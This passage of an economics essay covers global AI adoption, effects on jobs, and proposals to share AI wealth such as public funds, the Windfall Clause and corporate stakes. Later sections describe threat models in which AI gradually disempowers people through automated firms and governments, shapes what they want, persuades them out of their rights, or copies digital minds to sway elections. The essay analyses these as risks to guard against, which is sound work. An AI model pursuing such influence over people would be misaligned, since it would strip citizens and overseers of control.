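AI has spread to countries with almost none of the delay that Comin and Mestieri measured. Yan Liu and He Wang of the World Bank found that generative AI tools had reached nearly every economy within 16 months of ChatGPT's release. By March 2024, more than half of the visits to the leading tools came from middle-income countries, but less than 1% came from low-income countries.

Use of the tools still varies a great deal. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the global South. Both figures rose from the first half of the year, but the gap widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points.

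Anthropic's Economic Index, which analyses samples of conversations with Claude, shows larger differences. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for the country's population. The figure was 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. It also found that across countries, 1% more income per person went with about 0.7% more use. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income would use Claude about a fifth as much per person.

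By February 2026 the gap between countries had grown slightly. Anthropic found that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of the sum of all countries' per-person use, up from 45% in its previous report. Within the United States the gap was closing. The top five states' share of per-person use fell from 30% to 24% in six months. But the narrowing had slowed, and at the latest pace the states would reach roughly equal use per person in five to nine years.

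Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that income per person explains the differences in Claude use between countries well. Strauss reanalysed its data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (2026) and found that this isn't true of middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Rich countries can still use AI more than poor ones. Strauss also criticises a Financial Times headline, in *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), that said rich countries' greater use of AI risked deepening inequality. His objection is fair, because the data measure how much people use Claude and not what they earn from it. Claude is also only one product, and people in poorer countries may prefer free or local alternatives.

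A country can account for a large share of AI use even if few of its people use it. Anthropic reports that India accounted for 5.8% of all Claude use in November 2025, second only to the United States. Yet it ranked 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026). Three states and Delhi accounted for more than half of India's use, and about 45% of the tasks were from software jobs. So far, Claude is mainly a tool for the technology workforce in India, and these figures show little sign of farmers or labourers using it.

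Early users may also get more out of AI. People who had used Claude for at least six months had about a 10% higher success rate in their conversations, and most of the difference remained when Anthropic compared people doing similar tasks in the same country. These longer-term users may have learned from experience, in which case latecomers can too. But people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude and dropped out of the sample. Also, Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded.

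### Falling prices and the forecasts of divergence

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. Stanford's 2025 AI Index tracked the price of using the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard test of general knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. A clinic that could not afford such a system in 2022 could probably afford one by late 2024.

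This is the strongest evidence that AI tools will reach poor people, but the best systems cost much more than the cheapest adequate ones. The price difference matters little to someone who wants to know how to treat a child's fever, but more to a programmer in Lagos who competes for work with a programmer in London using the latest model. Someone without electricity or a phone gains little from either kind of system.

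The United Nations Development Programme warned in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) that AI could reverse the long narrowing of the gap between countries. The report focuses on Asia and the Pacific, where some countries are among the world's leaders in AI and others still lack reliable power and internet connections. Whether the gap widens again depends on what governments do, and the report does not measure a divergence that has already happened.

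In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund modelled how much AI could add to each country's growth, based on how much of its economy consists of work AI can help with, how well prepared it is to use AI, and whether it has access to the necessary data and technology. They found that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not close it.

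In this model, poor countries fall further behind but don't become poorer. Suppose a rich country has 20 times the income per person of a poor one, and AI raises output by 10% in the rich country and 4% in the poor one. The rich country would then have about 21 times the income per person. People in the poor country would still be better off than before, provided the gains reached them.

### What has happened to jobs

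A worker may have excellent access to AI and still lose income because of it. In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they did not find widespread displacement. One plausible explanation for the gap is that AI can replace a new graduate's book learning more easily than an older colleague's experience.

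Other research has found much smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official pay records. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Both findings could be right, because employers can stop hiring beginners without cutting the pay of existing staff. The Danish results also predate the AI agents of 2026. However, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, so some of the young Americans' difficulties may have had little to do with AI.

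Neither study is much evidence about the poor. The work people do with Claude belongs to occupations that pay an average of $47.90 an hour in the United States, well above the national average, according to Anthropic. Cleaners and care workers do few of the tasks AI has taken over, but they could still lose out if unemployed programmers and office workers began competing for their jobs.

Business Standard's *35% of Claude users see AI doing most of their work* reports that Claude's newest users bring it lower-paid kinds of work than the first users did. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI is reaching low-paid workers, because an executive who asks how to fix a tap is counted as doing a plumber's task. When Anthropic noticed a similar change in February, the cause was a rise in personal questions about things like sport and home repairs.

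### If human work loses its value

In each case where new technology raised poor people's incomes, someone wanted their labour. Kerala's fishermen could use a phone to get a better price because people still needed them to catch the fish. In Allen's account, British wages recovered because new factories needed workers. If machines could staff the factories too, more investment would bring more machine workers, and the demand for human workers that ended the pause might never arise.

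The Industrial Revolution was also slow. Output per worker grew by a little under 0.4% a year in the 60 years after 1770, and Crafts concludes that economists looking for a case of rapid labour-saving progress that badly hurt workers' share of income "must look elsewhere". This makes the period weaker evidence for both warnings and reassurances about AI, because it doesn't show what happens to wages when technology advances quickly and can do most kinds of work.

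Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* suggests that whether the gains from AI reach the poor could depend on how fast it progresses. In its model, wages stay flat or rise as long as AI no more than doubles the normal rate of growth. In the fastest scenarios, knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer even though the country is far richer. Evidence from the slow early years of AI might therefore be of little use for predicting the effects of a singularity, even if the studies that found small effects are right.

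Cheap goods would still help people whose wages fell, but only up to a point. Suppose a household earns and spends $20,000 a year, with a tenth of it going on things that AI makes 90% cheaper. It saves $1,800, so it is better off unless its income falls by more than 9%. Poor households spend most of their money on food, housing and transport. Unless AI also makes those much cheaper, a modest fall in wages would cancel the gain.

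The evidence so far supports cautious optimism that poor people in rich countries will have access to AI tools. Differences in AI use between American states are shrinking, and basic systems cost very little. No study described here shows a broad fall in low wages. But state-level data don't show whether poor people in each state use AI, and most poor people depend on wages or on public benefits funded partly by taxes on other people's wages. If human work lost most of its value, a free AI tutor or doctor would improve their lives but wouldn't replace the income they need for rent.

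Many people in poor countries have less to lose at first, because AI cannot yet plant rice or build a house. They also have more to gain from cheap AI medical advice, and the record of vaccines suggests that this advice could reach almost everyone if someone else paid for it. The history Comin and Mestieri describe gives less reason to expect incomes to catch up, since countries can get a technology early and still use it too little to close the gap. India's software industry shows how a poor country could even lose ground. Its programmers are among the country's heaviest users of AI. India sells their work to the rest of the world, and AI is improving fastest at that kind of work.

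## Could the gains be shared, and would the sharing last?

If machines did most of the work, most people would need an income other than wages. Providing one could be cheap relative to the size of the economy. Suppose output rises from 100 to 1,000, and workers used to earn 60 of the original 100. If wages then fell to zero, replacing them in full would take 60, or 6% of the new output. The United States already spends about 5% of its output on Social Security, its public pension system, so governments know how to make payments on this scale.

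But replacing the same wages would take 30% of output if the economy only doubled and 60% if it didn't grow at all. Sharing could therefore be hardest to afford early on, if machines replaced many workers before they made the economy much richer.

### How the main proposals work

The simplest proposal is to tax capital and pay everyone a basic income, a regular sum with no conditions. Economic Forces warned that savers invest less when governments tax capital, but the effect is smaller at a low rate. Savers who want 3% a year after tax would need to earn about 3.2% before tax if the rate were 6%, and 7.5% if it were 60%. The greater weakness is that a later government could repeal the tax, and the owners of the machines would have a strong incentive to lobby for repeal.

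A public wealth fund would instead hold shares in AI companies on behalf of all citizens, then pay them dividends or spend the returns on public services. The payments would grow with the companies, but citizens would also bear any losses. The US government invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, the government's stake rose in value to as much as $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion. A government that owns AI companies also has a conflict of interest when it regulates them. If it owned half of a company through the fund and a safety rule cut the company's value by $100 billion, the fund would lose $50 billion.

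The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a contract in which a company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous compared with the world economy. In an illustrative schedule, the company owes nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company that made $2 trillion in profit would owe $209 billion, or about $25 for each person on Earth.

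No company has come close to earning 1% of world output, so signing would cost little today. That makes the promise easy to obtain, but signing is weak evidence that a company would keep it. A company that rich might move its profits to one that hadn't signed, or be powerful enough to ignore a court.

Altman suggested in 2024 that people might receive a share of computing power, which they could use, sell or donate to research. This would give everyone something that an AI economy needs. But chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so people would need a continuing share of the newest chips rather than a one-time grant. Someone who had to sell their share every month to pay the rent would be no better off than if they had received cash.

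All of these schemes could fail if the number of recipients grew too fast. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that if every new person can draw on a common pool, the population may grow until resources run short. Humans reproduce slowly, but digital minds could copy themselves. If they qualified for payments, ten doublings of the population would shrink a $40,000 share to $39. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) suggests requiring anyone who creates a new mind to first set aside enough money to support it.

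### What governments and companies did in 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious plan in June. Under his bill, the largest AI companies would pay a single tax of half their stock into a public fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The fund would pay dividends and spend on housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). President Trump also wanted Americans to own part of companies such as OpenAI, but no legal mechanism existed for this (Stan, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, 2026).

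In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described talks about a much smaller stake. Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes to a government-run fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

Anthropic announced in October that it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the company would own the fund. The board could add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline that Anthropic hasn't disclosed. Like the Windfall Clause, this arrangement would give away more as the company grew, but the board could decline to add anything. The fund might donate to charities or make "direct distributions to specific populations", according to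 a company post quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The day after Anthropic's announcement, Elon Musk promised one SpaceX share to every child in America.

The table below shows what each plan would be worth if its shares were divided equally. It uses the $7 trillion figure for Sanders's fund from Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026), Stan's $850 billion valuation of OpenAI, and the figures for Anthropic and SpaceX from CNN's *Elon Musk says he will give a SpaceX share to*.

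| Plan | Value of the shares | Divided among | One-time value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | 340 million Americans | About $20,600 |
| OpenAI's 5% stake | $42.5 billion | 340 million Americans | $125 |
| Anthropic's 5% fund | $48 billion | 340 million Americans | About $140 |
| Anthropic's 5% fund | $48 billion | 8.2 billion people worldwide | About $6 |
| Musk's promise | $10.7 billion | 73 million American children | $146 |

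If a fund paid out 4% a year, Sanders's plan would give each American about $820 a year, and OpenAI's stake would give them $5. Small stakes could still become important after a singularity. If AI companies came to earn 950 of the 1,000 units in the earlier example, a 5% stake in all of them would bring in about 48 units, or four fifths of what workers used to earn.

Critics suspect the companies' motives. Mother Jones' *One SpaceX share per child* (2026) calls the promises of Anthropic and Musk a "misdirect" from the lack of regulation. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. The shares could benefit the public whatever the motive, but a government that accepted them in exchange for weaker safety rules might be making a bad bargain.

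Much less became law. The closest enacted scheme is Trump Accounts, which isn't specifically connected to AI. The US government pays $1,000 into an account for each child born from 2025 through 2028. *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) proposes similar accounts to give adults a stake in technology companies. The Trump administration has also announced 43 deals for company shares or rights to acquire them, but a government's investment gains don't automatically go to individuals.

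### What would make rich countries pay people abroad?

Sanders's dividends would go to Americans and Musk's shares to American children. Yet if superintelligence might kill everyone, people in every country bear the risk. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would die along with everyone else in a catastrophe, so they argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well. Nobody could compensate her after a catastrophe, so her compensation has to be a share of those benefits.

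Countries could also agree to share out of self-interest, as long as they don't know who will win. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of ending up with 1,000 units of income, while the loser gets 10. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the gamble is worth as much to each country as a guaranteed income of 100. If they agree that the winner will give the loser 100, that value rises to about 315. A country that had already won would gain nothing by signing, so they would have to make the agreement before the winner is known.

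Bostrom and colleagues also argue that great wealth makes small amounts of generosity much more important. They imagine a world so rich that 5% of its output could give everyone $40,000 a year. Output would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, which would take about 30 years at the 15% growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario. A country with an output of $1 quadrillion could give $1,000 to each of the world's poorest billion people by spending 0.1% of its output on foreign aid. That is almost a year's income at the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. Whether a rich country gave 0.1% or nothing would then matter far more than whether it gave 1% or 2%.

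The record of foreign aid makes such small transfers plausible but not secure. Rich donor countries gave about a third of 1% of their national income in 2024, and most have never met the nonbinding target of 0.7% that the United Nations set in 1970.

Moral principles therefore need some means of enforcement. Countries have the most bargaining power while AI companies still need their land, electricity, minerals and customers. Malaysia already sets conditions for foreign AI investors, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* (2026). As part of a $15 billion investment there, Google agreed to spend 600 million ringgit, roughly 1% of the total, on water supply and is expected to train 1,000 Malaysians in AI. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has also ordered a study of an AI wealth fund, but his government hasn't decided how to finance it or who would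 qualify.

A country can also buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's public fund does. Its citizens would then receive dividends as owners instead of relying on American voters' generosity. They would still depend on American courts and tax laws to protect their ownership, and the poorest countries could afford few shares without help.

### Why states and markets might stop serving people

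Even a generous scheme might not last if the government no longer needed its citizens' work, for the reasons Astral Codex Ten gave. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to companies, which people can influence because companies need workers and customers.

AI could remove this influence through a series of reasonable decisions, without any machine rebelling or seizing power by force. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one that uses faster and cheaper machines. A government that relies on AI officials may work better and save money. As these choices accumulate, more tax revenue comes from automated companies, which can use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them. AI systems may also produce more of the news and entertainment that shape what people want, which may make it harder for people to notice what they are losing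 or organise against it.

A government would then lose little by breaking its promises. If people produced nothing, cutting their transfer from 60 units to 40 would leave output unchanged and free 20 units for something else.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare this danger to the "resource curse". Rulers who live off oil revenue need few productive citizens, so they have less reason to pay for schools or share power. Drago and Laine fear that AI could create the same incentives everywhere. They favour stronger democratic institutions and AI that makes individuals more productive, because people who live only on transfers have little bargaining power.

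Modern pensions are some evidence against this pessimism. Democracies spend a great deal on retired people whose work nobody needs, partly because those people vote. But workers also support pensions because they have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves. Pensions might not survive if workers lost their power too.

### What oil states suggest

The political scientist Michael Ross argued in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that since about 1980, oil wealth has helped autocratic governments stay in power. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had challenged this idea, a form of the "resource curse", a year earlier. Using data spanning more than a century, they found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. The resource curse is therefore a risk but not inevitable.

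Norway is the most encouraging example. It taxes oil profits at 78%, saves much of the money in a public fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund each year. Progress's *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* contrasts this with Britain, arguing that Britain used its oil revenue to cut taxes for a lucky few. The article proposes a British National AI Dividend Fund, financed partly by royalties on public data, charges for scarce electricity connections and returns on public investment.

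Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its government has continued to need Norwegian workers and taxpayers. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can share a windfall, but not that democracy would survive if the state no longer needed people's work. Cameron adds that AI companies differ greatly from the industries behind the funds in Norway and Alaska. One important difference is that an AI company, unlike an oil field, could move abroad to avoid a tax.

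Alaska's oil dividend shows that even a democratic government can cut payments to its residents. The state has paid the dividend yearly from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he could. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the fund but doesn't guarantee the dividend.

Gulf monarchies such as Qatar get little of their income from their citizens but pay them generous benefits, so rulers sometimes share wealth even when they don't need their citizens' work. But those citizens have little power to change the government, and migrant workers, who make up most of Qatar's population, are largely excluded from the benefits.

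### Would owning capital protect people?

Even if people owned all the machines at the start, they might not be able to live off them indefinitely. British landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with great wealth and control of Parliament, but factories and railways created new kinds of capital, and over time their owners overtook many landowners. After a singularity, today's shareholders could similarly miss out on the fastest-growing companies, especially if those stayed private.

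Machines might also accumulate property, if the law allowed it. If humans began by owning everything and their share fell by a fifth each time the economy doubled, they would own only about 11% of it after ten doublings. The economy would by then be about 1,000 times larger, so people would be about 110 times as rich as before, even though they had lost most of their economic power.

Ownership may give people little control even before their share falls. Shareholders already find it hard to supervise managers who know far more about the company than they do, and it would be much harder if the managers were machines making thousands of decisions a second. So a public fund could own half of every AI company and still have little influence over what the companies did.

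This argument is weaker if the law prevents machines from owning property, because the wealth would then pass to other people, such as the founders of new companies. The aristocrats also lost ground to other humans, many of whom used their growing wealth to demand the vote. Still, the history is a good reason for a public fund to keep acquiring shares in new companies rather than hold a fixed stake in today's leading ones.

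### The post-growth proposal

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues think it is a mistake to pursue endless growth and then try to share the proceeds. They belong to the post-growth school, whose members want rich countries to pursue wellbeing, equality and environmental limits instead of higher output. They argue that companies competing for profit have incentives to build AI quickly and neglect safety.

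They would limit the energy and computing power that AI can use, turn the leading laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, and perhaps centralise development in an international institution modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. They prefer specialised tools to AI agents that make decisions for people. They would also cap very high incomes and use the gains from AI to guarantee everyone a socially useful job, because they worry that a basic income would leave people without a sense of purpose.

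Their strongest point is that removing the profit motive could slow the race between companies. It would do less to slow a race between countries, because a country that limited its computing power would need its rivals to do the same.

They also want AI to pursue "enough" instead of maximising anything. Bostrom's example of a machine told to make 32 paperclips shows why this might not be safe, since the machine could keep using resources to check its work. O'Neill and colleagues partly answer this by requiring a system to meet several needs while staying within environmental limits, but somebody would still have to make a superintelligence respect those limits.

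Sharing is also much harder without growth. By Bostrom and colleagues' figures, dividing the world's output equally in 2017 would have given each person about $17,000, adjusted for price differences. O'Neill and colleagues could reply that people can live well on less if public services meet their needs, but there is little evidence yet that an economy without growth would work on a large scale. Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh reviewed 561 studies of degrowth, a branch of post-growth, in 2024 and found that almost 90% offered opinions rather than analysis.

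O'Neill and colleagues themselves raise the objection that planning an economy without markets is too complicated, and suggest that advanced AI could do the calculations. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought the problem was deeper, because planners lack knowledge that people reveal only through what they buy and sell. Handing these decisions to AI could also speed up the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. O'Neill and colleagues want citizens to choose between plans by direct democracy, but they would depend heavily on AI to tell them what the choices were.

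The case for guaranteed jobs is mixed too. O'Neill and colleagues point out that retired people often find purpose in family, learning and community life, which suggests that people may not need paid work to have a purpose. A job that a machine could do better might feel pointless, though care work could be an exception if people wanted a human to do it.

### What to settle while human work still matters

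The most urgent arrangements are the ones that only people with bargaining power can secure. If machines replaced workers and soldiers, citizens would need new ways to stop a government or company from ignoring them. Courts and elected bodies would need firm control over automated police and armies before those forces replaced people. Citizens would also need AI advisers that worked for them, because a highly persuasive machine could otherwise talk them into giving up their rights.

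Public ownership should also come early, while AI companies still depend on local workers, public electricity grids and government permission. Alaska's experience suggests the law should protect the payments as well as the fund. Countries have to reach agreements before anyone knows which of them will win, since the winner would have no selfish reason to sign later.

Before there are many digital minds, governments would also have to decide whether they can own property or vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if digital minds had equal votes and could copy themselves freely, anyone able to pay for enough copies could win an election. One solution they describe is to divide a person's vote between that person and any minds they create. This would protect existing voters but give each new mind less than an equal vote, which would be unfair if these minds deserved the same rights as people.

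The size of the payments and the choice between a basic income and guaranteed jobs can wait, because voters who still control their government can change both later, as they learn how much machines produce and what people want to do with their time.
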